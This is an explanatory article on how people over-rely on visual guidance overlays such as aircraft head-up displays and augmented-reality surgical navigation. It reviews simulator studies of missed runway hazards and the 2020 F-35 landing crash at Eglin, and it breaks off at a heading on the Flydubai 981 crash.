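# Overreliance on AI visual guidance in safety-critical physical work

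## What visual guidance is and how people come to rely on it too much

Visual guidance is computer graphics that show a person doing physical work where to steer, look, cut or place a part. Graphics shown over the worker's view of the scene, whether on glass, in a headset, by projector or on a camera image, are called an overlay. Airline pilots have used overlays to land for decades, and surgeons, endoscopists (doctors who inspect the gut through a camera on a flexible tube) and assembly workers took them up later. Visual guidance is usually right, and people who find it right day after day have less and less reason to check it. Overreliance means that people follow wrong guidance, or fail to look for what it leaves out, when they could have checked.

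Surgeons usually reach the pituitary, a gland under the brain, through the nose. They guide their instruments by watching a monitor that shows the picture from an endoscope, here a thin rigid camera. Bone hides the carotid arteries on either side of the gland, so software can use a scan of the patient's head to draw the outline of each artery on the picture. The surgeon then drills between the outlines. *The Role of Virtual and Augmented Reality in Transsphenoidal Surgical Approaches*, a 2026 review of surgery by this route, links such overlays to better orientation and less switching between screens. But if the outlines are 2 mm too far to the left, the surgeon can't tell from the picture, because the arteries are out of sight.

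### From the sensor to the hand

Five steps lie between the artery and the drill: sense, compute, align, draw and act. An error can enter at any of them.

Sensing means measuring the scene. *Automatic Annotations by Augmented Reality‐Enabled Laparoscopic Surgery* describes a system for keyhole surgery in which an infrared camera tracks reflective spheres on the surgeon's camera, the instruments and the operating table, and a CT scan supplies the anatomy. The anatomy may have changed since the scan, or someone's arm may block the infrared camera's view of a sphere.

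The computing step interprets the measurements. It might label part of a scan as artery or a patch of video as a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall), or estimate where on the ground an aircraft is heading. Mistakes at this step can be hard to notice because every later step can still work correctly, so the worker may see a sharp, steady, well-placed outline of the wrong thing.

Registration is the step that aligns the computed model with the real scene. The keyhole system takes X-ray images during the operation and fits them to the CT scan. For shoulder replacement, *Evaluation of augmented reality guidance for glenoid pin placement* reports small tracking errors but registration errors beyond the accepted limits of 2 mm and 2 degrees, probably in part because the small shoulder socket offers few features to match. Soft organs such as the liver, lungs and kidneys are even harder to align because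 they change shape as the surgeon handles them. *The Use of Augmented Reality for Navigation*, a 2026 review, names accurate alignment as the main difficulty in abdominal and chest surgery.

The drawing step puts the result on the display, where it may appear late, too bright or at the wrong depth. In the acting step, the worker can reduce the error or add to it. In the shoulder study, the error at the end of the procedure was lower than the registration error alone. The investigators think users partly corrected the guidance using their experience and knowledge of the anatomy. A surgeon who follows the overlay without checking it loses that correction.

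### Displays and the symbols on them

A head-up display (HUD) is a transparent screen in front of the pilot that shows flight data over the outside view. Its optics focus the symbols at a great distance, so the pilot can read them without refocusing from the runway to the instrument panel. A helmet display puts similar symbols in front of the eye, and they move with the head. Headsets such as Microsoft's HoloLens do the same for surgeons and technicians, but they weigh roughly 400 to 800 grams and can strain the neck in long sessions. A projector displays the graphics on the workpiece or the patient's skin, so the worker doesn't need to wear a device. In endoscopy, the graphics usually appear on the video image, as outlines or as boxes around suspicious spots.

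See-through glass shows the world without delay but the graphics slightly late. With video, software can delay the picture until the graphics are ready, so the two match, but the worker sees only what the camera delivers.

Augmented reality (AR) generally means display technology that adds computer graphics to the real scene, usually tied to positions in it. In *Recent Advances in Augmented Reality*, Azuma, Baillot and Behringer define it more strictly as a system that combines real and virtual objects in a real environment, runs interactively in real time, and aligns the real and virtual objects with each other. Their definition does not require a particular type of display. A horizon line on a head-up display (HUD) meets it, but an airspeed figure on the same display does not, because there is nothing outside for the figure to align with.

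That horizon line is a conformal symbol, meaning that it lines up with the real object it refers to and moves with it. The airspeed figure is screen-fixed, so it stays in the same place on the display whatever the aircraft does. *Display Compellingness* (Wickens and Yeh, 2018), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that conformal symbols are meant to draw attention outward, so that the pilot takes in symbol and scene together. They can also be wrong in a way that a screen-fixed number can't, because a runway outline drawn in the wrong place can look exactly like a correct one. The FAA's guidance on approving cockpit displays, *AC 25-11B* (2014), therefore requires a HUD to alert the pilot if its glass has moved far enough to make the symbols misleadingly out of line.

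### How far off an overlay can be

Registration error is the distance or angle between where an overlay appears and where it should appear. When the error is an angle, simple trigonometry gives the size of the mistake in the world:

shift = distance × tan(angle)

An error of one degree moves an overlay about 9 mm on an object half a metre away, which is the working distance for a surgeon or a fitter. At 9 km, where a pilot might be looking for a runway, the same error moves it about 157 m.

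The FAA's tolerance for conformal symbols is much tighter, at 5 milliradians (about 0.29 degrees) in the centre of the display. That still allows an error of 45 m at 9 km, roughly the width of a large runway. The tolerance is looser towards the edges of the display, and it excludes additional errors from the aircraft's sensors and windshield. The shift caused by a fixed angular error shrinks as the aircraft gets closer, to 5 m at 1 km, so the outline moves closer to the runway during the approach. But if the aircraft's measured position is 20 m off to one side, the runway outline stays 20 m off throughout the approach.

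Delay also causes angular error, but only during movement. If a headset draws its graphics 20 milliseconds late while the wearer's head turns at 50 degrees a second, the overlay is off by one degree, the same 9 mm at arm's length. The worker can see this error because the graphics drift against the scene, whereas a fixed misalignment over a hidden artery gives no such cue.

Surgical systems now have average errors below 9 mm. *Augmented reality system for endoscopic pituitary surgery with automatic registration* reports average overlay errors on a model of the anatomy of 2.4 mm with a conventionally tracked endoscope and 1.1 mm with its automatic method. The 2026 pituitary review cites a system with an average error of 2.23 mm in five patients. These are averages, but a surgeon has to worry about the error at the particular spot where they are operating.

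### Trust, reliance and the errors that follow

Trust is a person's belief that the guidance is right. An endoscopist who thinks that detection software picks up nearly every polyp trusts it, even when it is switched off. Reliance is acting on the guidance, so unlike trust it shows in behaviour. A fitter who tightens the bolt under the arrow relies on the arrow. People can rely on guidance they don't trust, or trust guidance without relying on it. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's influential review, gives several reasons for this, including workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill. A hurried fitter may follow an arrow he doubts because finding the right page of the manual takes longer. Reliance alone therefore does not show what someone believes about the guidance.

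Calibrated trust rises and falls with the accuracy of the guidance in the situation at hand. A surgeon with calibrated trust follows an outline closely over bone and loosely over a liver that has shifted since the scan. Lee and See add two finer measures. Resolution is how much trust changes when accuracy changes a lot, so a surgeon who trusts an overlay accurate to 10 mm almost as much as one accurate to 1 mm has poor resolution. Specificity is whether a person's trust applies to a particular function and moment or to the system as a whole. For overlays, specificity over time is probably harder to achieve, because accuracy can fall during an operation while the line looks the same.

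Calibration also assumes that someone can find out what the right answer was. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that the idea suits well-defined problems and that researchers have stretched it to decisions where no such answer exists. Most visual guidance deals with well-defined problems, since an outline either lies over the artery or it doesn't. Overlays that mark the estimated edge of a tumour are less clear-cut. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*, a 2026 review, advises surgeons to treat them as navigational aids because they do not show the true microscopic margin. The surgeon cannot check such a line by eye, and an alignment test cannot settle the judgement of how much healthy tissue to sacrifice for safety.

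When people trust visual guidance more than its accuracy warrants, two kinds of mistake become likely. A commission error is acting on guidance that is wrong, as when a surgeon drills at the marker although the visible bone shows that the marker is off. An omission error is missing something because the guidance did not point to it, as when an inspector passes a cracked weld that has no box around it. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka counts as commission errors both the person who never checks and the person who sees contrary evidence but follows the guidance anyway. Making the evidence easier to see may help the first person but does little for the second, who has already seen it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found complacency in experts as well as novices, mostly when several tasks competed for attention, and found that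 simple practice did not remove it.

Even perfectly accurate guidance can cause trouble by drawing attention away from other things. Attentional tunnelling is staying fixed on one source of information for so long that a person misses other important events, as when a pilot watches the flight-path symbol all the way down an approach and never looks at the engine instruments. Wickens (2005), in *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, lists head-up symbols and compelling three-dimensional displays among the conditions that produce it. Inattentional blindness is failing to notice a visible but unexpected thing while attending to something else. It can happen even when someone is looking straight at the thing, as when a mechanic follows arrows from bolt to bolt across a leaking hose and does not notice the leak.

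Deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after working with assistance, takes longer to appear. For example, a pilot who has flown with a head-up display (HUD) for years may become slow on the ordinary instruments. In its 2025 position paper *Head-Up Display (HUD) and Vision Systems*, IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, asks pilots to stay in practice on both the HUD and the ordinary instruments.

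### Advice on the object and advice beside it

Much of this would also apply to a recommendation on a separate screen, but an overlay adds three difficulties. The most obvious is that it can hide evidence that it is wrong. IFALPA warns that a head-up display may hide lights, traffic and objects, especially at night, in low visibility and in rain or snow. Wickens and Yeh distinguish this from tunnelling, in which the pilot's attention is stuck on the symbol. A bright symbol makes an aircraft behind it harder to see, whatever the pilot is attending to. Turning down the brightness can help with that, but it would not help with tunnelling.

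An overlay also directs the eyes before judgement begins. A doctor with a report on a second monitor can study the image and form a view before comparing the two. A box on the live image appears with the image, so the doctor looks at it before forming an independent view. *Will You Be Aware?* (2025) calls this a paradox of AR, because the guidance is useful for controlling gaze, but that control can also take attention away from the rest of the scene.

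An overlay can also be mistaken for part of the object it covers. *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Tools Across the Hepato-Pancreato-Biliary Surgical Pathway*, a review of liver and pancreas surgery, describes a display that shows the tumour in green and the planned cut in red on the live picture of the liver, and likens it to "X-ray vision". That comparison is too generous, because an X-ray image records the body as it is at that moment, while the green shape is a model from an earlier scan, placed where the software estimates the tumour now lies. Because the model appears on the liver rather than on a second monitor, it looks like an actual tumour.

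If the real object is visible, users can immediately see that an overlay's outline is misplaced, which they cannot do with a diagram on another screen. This is a real benefit for runways and bolts, but much less of one for arteries under bone, where the guidance is most useful and hardest to check. People also do not always change their behaviour when they see an error. *Scene Awareness While Using Multiple Navigation Aids in AR Search* (2025) reports that in a search task with AR arrows, many participants kept every arrow in view even though they could tell that the arrows were unstable and inaccurate.

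### Machine learning and fixed rules

The outline, the arrow and the box can come from different kinds of software. HUDs, including those in the two crash investigations, use instruments to measure the aircraft's attitude and path, and fixed geometric rules to place the symbols. The overlays in the older surgical experiments also rely on geometry, along with scans and tracking cameras. Most step-by-step assembly instructions are scripts that people wrote in advance. Polyp detection uses machine learning, with software trained on large numbers of labelled images to recognise polyps. The sinus surgery navigator is a tracking system to which its maker added machine learning, and whether that addition contributed to the reported injuries is in dispute.

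Both kinds matter because a bright line hides what is behind it and draws the eye whether a gyroscope or a neural network put it there. Decades of cockpit research on attention therefore apply fairly well to newer tools, but findings about catching errors apply less well. Sensor-driven overlays often fail as a whole. If the glass slips or the tracker loses its marker, every symbol shifts together, and engineers can build alarms for such faults because they know about them in advance. A learned detector can be right about one patch of bowel wall and wrong about the next with no equipment fault, and if it misses a polyp, the screen looks the same as it does when there is no polyp.

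## Head-up displays and the unexpected aircraft on the runway

An airliner descending through cloud follows a radio beam that marks the path to the runway. At the decision height, often 200 feet, the pilot must see the runway or its lights, or climb away. With ordinary instruments, the pilot looks down at the panel to fly and up through the windscreen to look for the runway. A head-up display (HUD) overlays the pilot's view of the area where the runway will appear with the horizon line, speed, height, deviation from the beam and usually a symbol showing the aircraft's direction of travel. Some HUDs also draw an outline of the runway.

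Airlines bought head-up displays largely to save money. *Pilots' Reactions to Different Types of Alerts When Using Head-Up Displays* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes their main purpose as an affordable way to keep taking off and landing in bad weather. The alternative is better equipment on the ground. A FlightGlobal article, written when airlines were still a potential market for the displays, put the cost of that equipment at about $600,000 for a runway that already had instrument guidance and $2.6 million for one that had none.

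The HUD makes flying more precise. In the simulator experiment by Zheng and colleagues, twelve Airbus A320 captains flew an approach by hand after an engine fire. Their average error in the angle of descent was 1.22 degrees with the HUD and 1.89 degrees with the ordinary display. In most other comparisons, pilots also flew more precisely with the HUD.

### The jet that two pilots never saw

*Cognitive issues in head-up displays* (Fischer, Haines and Price, 1980) reports a NASA study in which eight airline pilots flew a Boeing 727 simulator. Each flew 18 approaches with a head-up display (HUD) and 13 with conventional instruments, in low visibility, turbulence and wind shear. The pilots held their height and sideways position better with the HUD. Then, without warning, a wide-body jet taxied onto the runway ahead. Pilots took 4.13 seconds on average to respond with the HUD and 1.75 seconds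 without it, and two of the eight never saw the jet with the HUD. At 140 knots, a typical landing speed, an airliner travels about 170 metres in the extra 2.4 seconds.

On some approaches the experimenters also gave the pilots wrong guidance, shifting the beam sideways so that the runway appeared away from where the instruments had led them to expect it. Seven of the eight reported that they stopped using the HUD and steered for the runway they could see. So these pilots mostly avoided the commission error but were much worse at avoiding the omission error, probably because every pilot breaking out of cloud is looking for a runway and hardly any are looking for a jet parked on it.

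The evidence is weak, though. Long (1994), in *Implications of Object vs. Space Based Theories of Attention*, points out that an experimenter drew two pilots' attention to the jet, which left four unprompted trials with the HUD and two without it. The original researchers ran no statistical test on the difference. Even at face value, two misses in eight is compatible with a true miss rate from about 3% to 65%. In a similar experiment by Weintraub, Haines and Randle in 1985, six of eight pilots missed the jet with a HUD.

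There was also a problem of design. The HUD and the panel differed in three ways, and the experiment couldn't tell them apart:

- The HUD was in front of the windscreen and the panel was below it.
- The HUD showed modern symbols that combined several readings, while the panel had round dials.
- Pilots had to refocus to read the panel, which was about a metre away, but not to read the HUD.

Fischer and colleagues suspected that the display's format delayed HUD users in seeing the jet. Late in the approach, the HUD was the most accurate guidance its users had, so they had a reason to keep looking at it. For pilots with dials, the most accurate guidance at that point was the view outside, so they would have turned to the runway and seen the jet earlier, wherever the dials were mounted.

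### The same symbols, head-up and head-down

The experiment usually cited as Wickens and Long, which Long's thesis describes in detail, dealt with all three differences. Thirty-two licensed pilots, with 70 to 4,250 hours of flying, each flew 36 simulated approaches. A projector showed the flight symbols on the same large screen as the outside scene, either over the spot where the runway would come into view or 13 degrees lower, in a black area shaped like an instrument panel. The format and viewing distance were therefore the same in both positions.

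Half the pilots had conformal guidance, with a drawn runway and a flight-path symbol. The other half steered by two needles that showed how far the aircraft was from the beam. The height of the cloud base varied, so the pilots did not know when the runway would appear. On the last approach, in good visibility, a wide-body jet taxied into take-off position.

Pilots with the symbols head-up took significantly longer to begin climbing away (p < .04), so position alone can slow the response. But Long excluded seven pilots' data before running the test. One had taken part in a similar earlier study and was not surprised. The other six had seen the jet and waited to find out whether it would take off in time, which was reasonable because at 90 knots and 200 feet up on a normal descent, they were about 25 seconds from the runway. That left 25 pilots across four conditions, and their response times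 still included some time spent deciding as well as noticing.

The evidence that conformal symbols reduced the delay is less clear than later citations suggest. The delay was close to significant among pilots with the needles (p < .06) and far from significant among those with the drawn runway (p < .47). Long reads this as a sign that conformal symbols help. However, a direct comparison of the two delays found no reliable difference (p < .27), though with so few pilots it had little power to detect one.

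The steering results are more reliable because every approach supplied data. Before the runway came into view, pilots flew more accurately with head-up symbols, whichever symbol set they used. Afterward, only pilots whose symbols included a drawn runway kept that advantage. Speed control was worse head-up once the runway was visible, presumably because pilots had to read their speed from plain digits against the scenery.

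After they had encountered the jet, all 16 pilots with conformal symbols and 11 of the 16 with needles said they preferred the head-up display. Pilots' preference for the display is therefore a poor guide to how it affects their response to a surprise.

### Attention to places and attention to objects

Psychologists had two theories of visual attention that might explain why a pilot would miss a jet in plain view directly behind the symbols. The theories lead to nearly opposite advice for designers.

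In the place-based theory, attention works like a spotlight. People process everything inside the beam together, and moving the beam takes time. A HUD should therefore help, because the symbols and the runway fall inside the same beam, and moving them closer together should help more. Under this theory, though, items very close together can interfere with each other.

The object-based theory holds that the visual system first groups parts of a scene by cues such as shared colour and motion, and that attention then goes to one group at a time. HUD symbols are usually bright green, and most stay still on the glass while the outside scene moves past, so the symbols form one group and the outside scene another, even when they overlap. A pilot attending to the symbols would have to switch attention to take in the runway, and moving the two closer together would not remove that need.

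*Attentional Limitations with Head-Up Displays* (McCann, Foyle and Johnston, 1993) tested whether people need to switch attention between a HUD and the scene behind it. Twenty students watched a simple night approach on a computer screen, with a blue HUD over a yellow runway. A three-letter cue on either the HUD or the runway told them which of the two to search for a shape. A diamond meant land and a stop sign meant go around. The researchers kept the distances between the items roughly equal, so if attention moved only through space, it would have had about as far to travel whether or not the cue and the shape were both on the HUD or both on the runway.

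Switching nonetheless slowed the students. They were 148 milliseconds slower to find the runway shape when the cue had been on the HUD than when it had been on the runway. Switching from the runway to the HUD slowed them by 63 milliseconds. The group they were not searching also contained a decoy shape. When the cue and target were both on the HUD, or both on the runway, a decoy that called for the opposite response had practically no effect, which suggests that the students hardly processed the other group.

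This supports the object-based account, but 148 milliseconds is only about a sixteenth of the delay in the 727 simulator. The students weren't flying, and they knew that half the trials would require a switch, so McCann and colleagues expected the delay in a cockpit to be larger. Even so, the time needed to switch attention can hardly explain a delay of more than two seconds. It seems more likely that pilots who missed the jet switched their attention late or not at all.

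In *Head-Up Displays* (Sanford, Foyle and colleagues, 1993), fourteen men used a joystick to fly a simulated aircraft through turbulence, trying to stay at 100 feet while following a zigzag line of small pyramids on the ground. A digital height reading appeared close to the path, about 8 degrees away, about 16 degrees away, or not at all. The reading improved height-keeping equally in all three positions, but it made path-following worse only when it was close to the path.

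This result is the opposite of what the spotlight theory predicts, and it doesn't fit the strict object-based theory either, since distance should not have mattered. Sanford and colleagues suggested that distance forces the eyes to move, which breaks the fixation on the symbols. People who have to look away from the path to read a number know they have done so, but when the number lies on top of the path, they have no cue to return their attention to the path.

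This experiment also had a flaw, because the distant readings appeared against a plain sky and the near one against moving ground. Foyle, Dowell and Hooey (2001), in *Cognitive Tunneling in Head-Up Display (HUD) Superimposed Symbology*, repeated the test with 32 men, matched the brightness of sky and ground, and added a distant position below the horizon. The pattern held, with path-following worse when the digits were directly over the path than when they were 7.7 degrees or more away. The evidence was weaker for the comparison with no digits, which reached significance only on the more lenient one-sided test.

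Moving symbols away from the flight path is therefore a standard suggestion, which Miles and Rosas (2023) list alongside conformal symbols. The advice is hard to follow on an approach, because the runway is in the middle of the view and the pilot most needs the symbols that show whether the aircraft is heading for it.

### Why conformal symbols may help

If symbols seem separate from the world because they move differently from it, symbols that move with the world should seem part of it. Shelden, Foyle and McCann (1997) tested this in *Effects of Scene-Linked Symbology on Flight Performance*, using the same kind of flying task. In one version, the height gauge stayed fixed on the screen. In another, a series of gauges appeared to lie along the ground path and grew larger as the aircraft approached.

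Both the fixed gauge and the gauges on the ground improved height-keeping. Compared with having no gauge, the fixed gauge made path-following slightly worse (p = .055), while the gauges on the ground improved it. Thirty more participants then flew with one of three kinds of ground gauge: a frozen one, one that showed the compass heading, which was irrelevant to the task, or one that showed height. Only the height gauges improved path-following. Extra markers and movement were not enough by themselves, so reading the gauges apparently helped people take in the path only when they needed the information.

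A drawn runway could work the same way, since a pilot who attends to the symbol also attends to the runway under it. That would explain why the pilots in Long's study still steered better with conformal symbols after the real runway came into view.

The Ames experiments are much weaker evidence that the outline helps pilots notice the jet, because they measured how well people followed a path they had been told to follow and included no surprises. According to the object-based theory, an outline that matches the runway should draw the pilot's attention to the runway and exclude roads and car parks. But the outline doesn't match an aircraft standing on the tarmac. The pilot might be more likely to notice the aircraft because it is on an object they are attending to, or their visual system might exclude it along with the car parks. The only direct evidence comes from Long's 25 pilots, and it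 can't settle the question.

### Expected and unexpected events

Pooling helps with samples this small. In *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000) combined every study they could find that compared the same information presented head-up and head-down. Performance was better with the HUD on most tasks. The exceptions were steering in cruise flight and noticing entirely unexpected events on final approach. Conformal symbols produced better performance overall than non-conformal ones.

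The HUD's position over the outside scene helps pilots when they know what to look for. In *Allocation of Attention With Head-Up Displays*, a study for the US aviation regulator, Wickens and Ververs (1998) had pilots watch for other aircraft in simulated cruise flight. The pilots detected the traffic better with the HUD. Adding information to the display slowed them down, and dimming that information recovered some of the loss. Clutter therefore affects the detection of expected events too, but in these conditions the benefit of not having to look down at the panel was greater.

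The figures below come from two later papers by an overlapping team, *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) and *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009). Both pooled simulator results differently, by adding up the pilots who missed an event across studies.

| Kind of event | Missed with a HUD | Missed without a HUD |
|---|---|---|
| All events | 39% | 31% |
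| Outside the window | 36% | 27% |
| Inside the cockpit | 46% | 51% |
| First surprise of the experiment | 37% | 48% |
| Later rare events | 40% | 28% |

The first two rows agree with the earlier work. The row for first surprises seems to contradict it, since pilots without a HUD missed more, although the difference was not significant. Wickens and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the "highway in the sky" used in several of the studies without a HUD, a tunnel drawn on the instrument panel that pilots steer through. Such displays draw the eyes down, and pilots flying with one missed 45% of events outside the window, compared with 22% for pilots without one.

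Pooling pilots from different experiments mixes the effect of the HUD with the effects of everything else that differed between the experiments. Fadden and colleagues compared equivalent displays, so their result deserves more weight on this point. The table does show that even without a HUD, pilots missed more than a quarter of the events outside the window, although all of the events were visible.

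### Automation, alerts and later simulators

A NASA experiment shows that people can often miss an obstacle on the runway even without a HUD. In *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues had 60 people who were not pilots fly, or monitor, the last five minutes of a simple landing. About ten seconds before touchdown, a truck drove onto the runway. Of the 20 people who only watched while the automation flew, 85% failed to report the truck, as did 75% of those who flew entirely by hand and 50% of those who steered while the automation held the speed.

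Afterwards the researchers asked all participants whether they had seen anything on the runway, which hinted that there had been something to see. They then ran the landing again with a small plane crossing in front, and half the participants missed that too. The share who missed the hazard fell from 85% to 45% in the group that only monitored, but barely changed in the group that flew manually (75% to 70%). The researchers explain this by saying that participants who only monitored had attention to spare once they knew to use it, whereas those flying by hand did not.

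Kennedy (2021), in *Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task*, returned to the truck scenario and found that people with wider pupils, a sign of mental effort, were more likely to have noticed the truck. Earlier research that she reviews found that people who miss an object often look at it for as long as people who notice it. That finding complicates the usual argument for HUDs, which is that they keep pilots looking outside.

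The participants were novices, and trained pilots would surely do better, but the comparison between levels of automation suggests that pilots can miss a hazard when they have too little to do as well as when they have too much. A HUD that makes flying easier will therefore not necessarily free their attention for the runway.

Newer simulator studies with real HUDs have not overturned the earlier findings. *Influence of Head up Display on Visual Fatigue and Eye-Hand Discoordination* (2022) examined runway incursions in an A320 simulator. Pilots' eye and hand movements were mismatched 18.75% of the time with the HUD and 8.40% with the ordinary display, and pilots showed signs of greater visual fatigue with the HUD. Neither percentage measures how often pilots missed an unexpected aircraft, so the study is only indirect evidence on that question.

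Zheng and colleagues instead measured how quickly captains reacted to alerts. Captains took 3.98 seconds to react to an engine fire with the HUD and 3.57 without it. For a landing-gear fault, they took 5.42 seconds with it and 4.69 without. Both alerts appeared on the panel below the HUD. Reaction times to a wind-shear warning, which the HUD did display, did not differ significantly. It seems that pilots using a HUD can be slow to notice alerts in the cockpit as well as hazards on the runway. But every captain flew with the ordinary display in the morning and the HUD in the afternoon, so tiredness may account for some of the delay.

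### How much weight the simulator evidence can bear

Each participant supplies only one useful data point, because after the first unexpected jet a pilot starts checking for others, as Kennedy's second run showed. The samples are therefore small, and no single experiment here would settle whether HUDs make pilots worse at detecting unexpected aircraft. The case that they do rests on several weak results that mostly agree, and on a mechanism that the Ames experiments tested separately.

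The studies don't all agree. A 1993 follow-up by Wickens, Martin-Emerson and Larish found response times of 22.47 seconds with a head-up display and 16.25 seconds with a head-down display, but the difference was not reliable. Long suspects that the hazard was too ambiguous, which would fit such slow responses.

Long also reports a test in real aircraft with the opposite result. Richard Newman, whose company evaluated a HUD for the US regulator, told him that crews had flown approaches in a small twin-engined aircraft with a HUD on the left side only. When a runway incursion occurred on some approaches, the pilots with the HUD noticed it sooner than the pilots beside them. The details were proprietary, and how much the crews expected an incursion is unknown. If they met more than one, they had probably begun to look for them, and Fadden and colleagues would predict a HUD advantage in that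 case.

Long wondered whether the impairment might vanish outside the laboratory, because a simulator's symbols and scenery are both computer graphics and may be hard to tell apart. Real symbols look translucent against a solid, textured world. But on the object-based theory, this sharper difference should make the symbols and scenery more likely to form separate groups, and so harder to attend to together. The simulators could therefore be exaggerating the effect or understating it.

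A better objection is that many of the pooled studies tested pilots flying alone. Airliners have two pilots, and Hooey and colleagues expect the second to lower the miss rate. They suggest that airlines could require one pilot to look outside whenever the other is using the HUD.

The Flight Safety Foundation cites a 1990 study of civil jet accidents between 1959 and 1989, which concluded that head-up guidance could likely have prevented 31% of them. This estimate was made in hindsight, the fleet has changed a great deal since, and other cockpit improvements may already prevent some of these accidents, but 31% is still a large share. However, Prinzel and Risser (2004), in *Head-Up Displays and Attention Capture*, a NASA review, note that a number of accidents have shown the costs of HUDs, and a US military report named a HUD as a contributing factor after a pilot failed to see a barrier on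 a runway.

The HUD helps pilots on every approach and hinders them only on the rare one when something they have no reason to expect is on the runway. Long concluded that the HUD was worth keeping and that pilots should learn about this weakness before they encountered it.

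## Two crash investigations that examined the pilot's display

Researchers can repeat a simulated approach with and without a head-up display (HUD) and compare the two. Crash investigators have only one flight to study, but its danger, darkness and tiredness are real. In two cases, investigators looked closely at the overlay the pilot was using. On 19 May 2020, a US Air Force F-35A fighter crashed on landing at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida after its pilot noticed that the symbols in his helmet were misaligned. On 19 March 2016, a Flydubai Boeing 737 crashed at Rostov-on-Don in Russia, killing all 62 people on board. Its captain was flying by a HUD that was apparently working as designed. Neither display used machine learning.

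### A helmet display one degree too low

The F-35 pilot's helmet projects the flight symbols onto the visor, replacing a conventional head-up display. The software has to calculate where the helmet is pointing to place a symbol over the horizon or the runway, so an error in the helmet's alignment shifts every symbol meant to line up with the outside world.

The pilot, a qualified instructor, was leading two F-35s home from night training. As he approached the runway at about 9:25 p.m., an automatic mode called speed hold was keeping the fighter at 202 knots. Air Force Times reports that this was normal at that stage, but the pilot should have disengaged speed hold before landing to let the aircraft slow down. About five miles out, he noticed that the helmet symbols, which sat about one degree too low, did not match the horizon.

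An error of one degree is about 160 m at five nautical miles, but its effect on the approach depends on how the pilot uses the symbols. If the flight-path symbol appears one degree too low, a pilot who places it on the near end of the runway is really heading one degree above that point. The aircraft drifts high, the runway sinks in the view, and the pilot has to steepen the descent to keep the symbol on it. If a pilot starts on a normal three-degree slope five nautical miles out and only holds the symbol on the near end of the runway, the aircraft will be about 91 m up instead of 52 m when it is one kilometre from the runway.

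The Eglin pilot compared the helmet symbols with the radio beam of the instrument landing system and adjusted his aiming point by eye. The comparison showed that the fighter was above the normal slope with its nose lower than usual. When he tried to correct this, the symbols moved further out of alignment. He was also aiming towards unlit ground in front of the runway, which he later called a "black abyss". The display's green glow, which the humid air made worse, increasingly distracted him, although he had turned the brightness down.

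The F-35 pilot spent about 103 seconds compensating for the display without checking his airspeed or his angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Either reading would have shown him that he was flying too fast, because an aircraft needs a smaller angle of attack to stay up at higher speeds. The F-35 touched down at 202 knots and 5.2 degrees instead of roughly 150 knots and about 13 degrees, with about three-quarters more kinetic energy than it should have had.

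At that speed he had to push the stick forward to get the aircraft onto the runway, and all three sets of wheels hit together. The nose bounced up, he pushed forward again to stop it, and the fighter began to pitch up and down more and more violently. He tried to correct this for about five seconds. His rapid forward and backward commands then overwhelmed the flight control system, which held the tail surfaces in a position that forced the nose down. He pulled back and selected full afterburner to climb away, but the tail did not respond, and he ejected. His injuries were not life-threatening. The aircraft, worth $176 million, rolled, caught fire and was a total loss.

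### What the Air Force board blamed

The Air Force published the report of its accident investigation board on 30 September 2020. The board named two causes: the pilot landed too fast, and the tail worked against his commands after touchdown, so that he could not recover from the bouncing. It then named four contributing factors:

- He landed with speed hold engaged and used an alternative method of cross-checking.
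- The misaligned helmet display distracted him at a critical point in the flight.
- Fatigue had impaired his thinking.
- He did not know enough about the aircraft's flight control logic.

The pilot understandably did not know how the flight control system behaved under such commands, since the investigators themselves had only just discovered it. If the tail had responded to his commands, he might have climbed away despite his speed, in which case the misaligned display would not have contributed to a crash.

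The display was a contributing factor, and the investigation described conditions that help explain how a one-degree error could hold an instructor's attention for so long. Automatic speed control had led to less emphasis on cross-checking speed, presumably because pilots see little need to check a number that the aircraft controls. The aircraft had no conventional HUD to fall back on. A modification that allows fine alignment of the helmet display existed, but it had been deferred on this aircraft. The pilot had never practised landing with a misaligned display in the simulator.

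He was also tired. He told investigators his sleep had been getting worse and he felt tired more often in the F-35 than in the F-15E he had flown before. Many F-35 pilots feel slightly more fatigued than usual, according to the investigation report, which linked this to the way the aircraft supplies oxygen. He was also preoccupied because a contact of one of his contacts had tested positive for Covid-19 and he might have to quarantine.

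With so many conditions involved, it is uncertain how much the display contributed to the crash. A board of this kind needs only to find that a factor more likely than not contributed. Nobody can say whether the same tired pilot, with a perfectly aligned helmet, would have remembered to disengage speed hold. The evidence against the display is mostly his own account and the timing, since he was busy with the symbols during the 103 seconds in which he should have been slowing down. This is fairly good evidence that the display distracted him, but weaker evidence that he would have landed safely without the distraction.

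### Knowing that the overlay is wrong

The pilot did not blindly obey the symbols, and his trust in the display was well calibrated because it fell as soon as the display proved inaccurate. Calibrated trust is supposed to protect people from bad guidance, but it did not protect him.

Most pilots who received wrong guidance in the NASA simulator said they stopped using the HUD, which they could do because the runway was in plain view. At Eglin the area around the runway was dark, and even with a one-degree error the symbols gave the pilot information about where the fighter was heading that he could not easily get by looking outside. He no longer trusted the symbols, but he kept using them and corrected for the error in his head.

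A faulty overlay can take up more attention after the user notices the fault than before. A pilot can take in a correct flight-path symbol at a glance. If he knows the symbol is wrong, he has to read it, allow for the error, compare the result with another instrument, and repeat this every few seconds as the aircraft moves. The pilot's fixation fits the definition of attentional tunnelling, but it came from working on a real problem rather than from believing a compelling symbol.

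This limits what warnings can achieve. A misalignment alert like the one the FAA expects of HUDs would have told the Eglin pilot only what he had already noticed. He needed a quick way to realign the symbols or another source for the same information, and enough practice to make the change without much thought. A reminder about his speed would also have helped, even if it didn't mention the helmet.

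### Flight 981's two approaches

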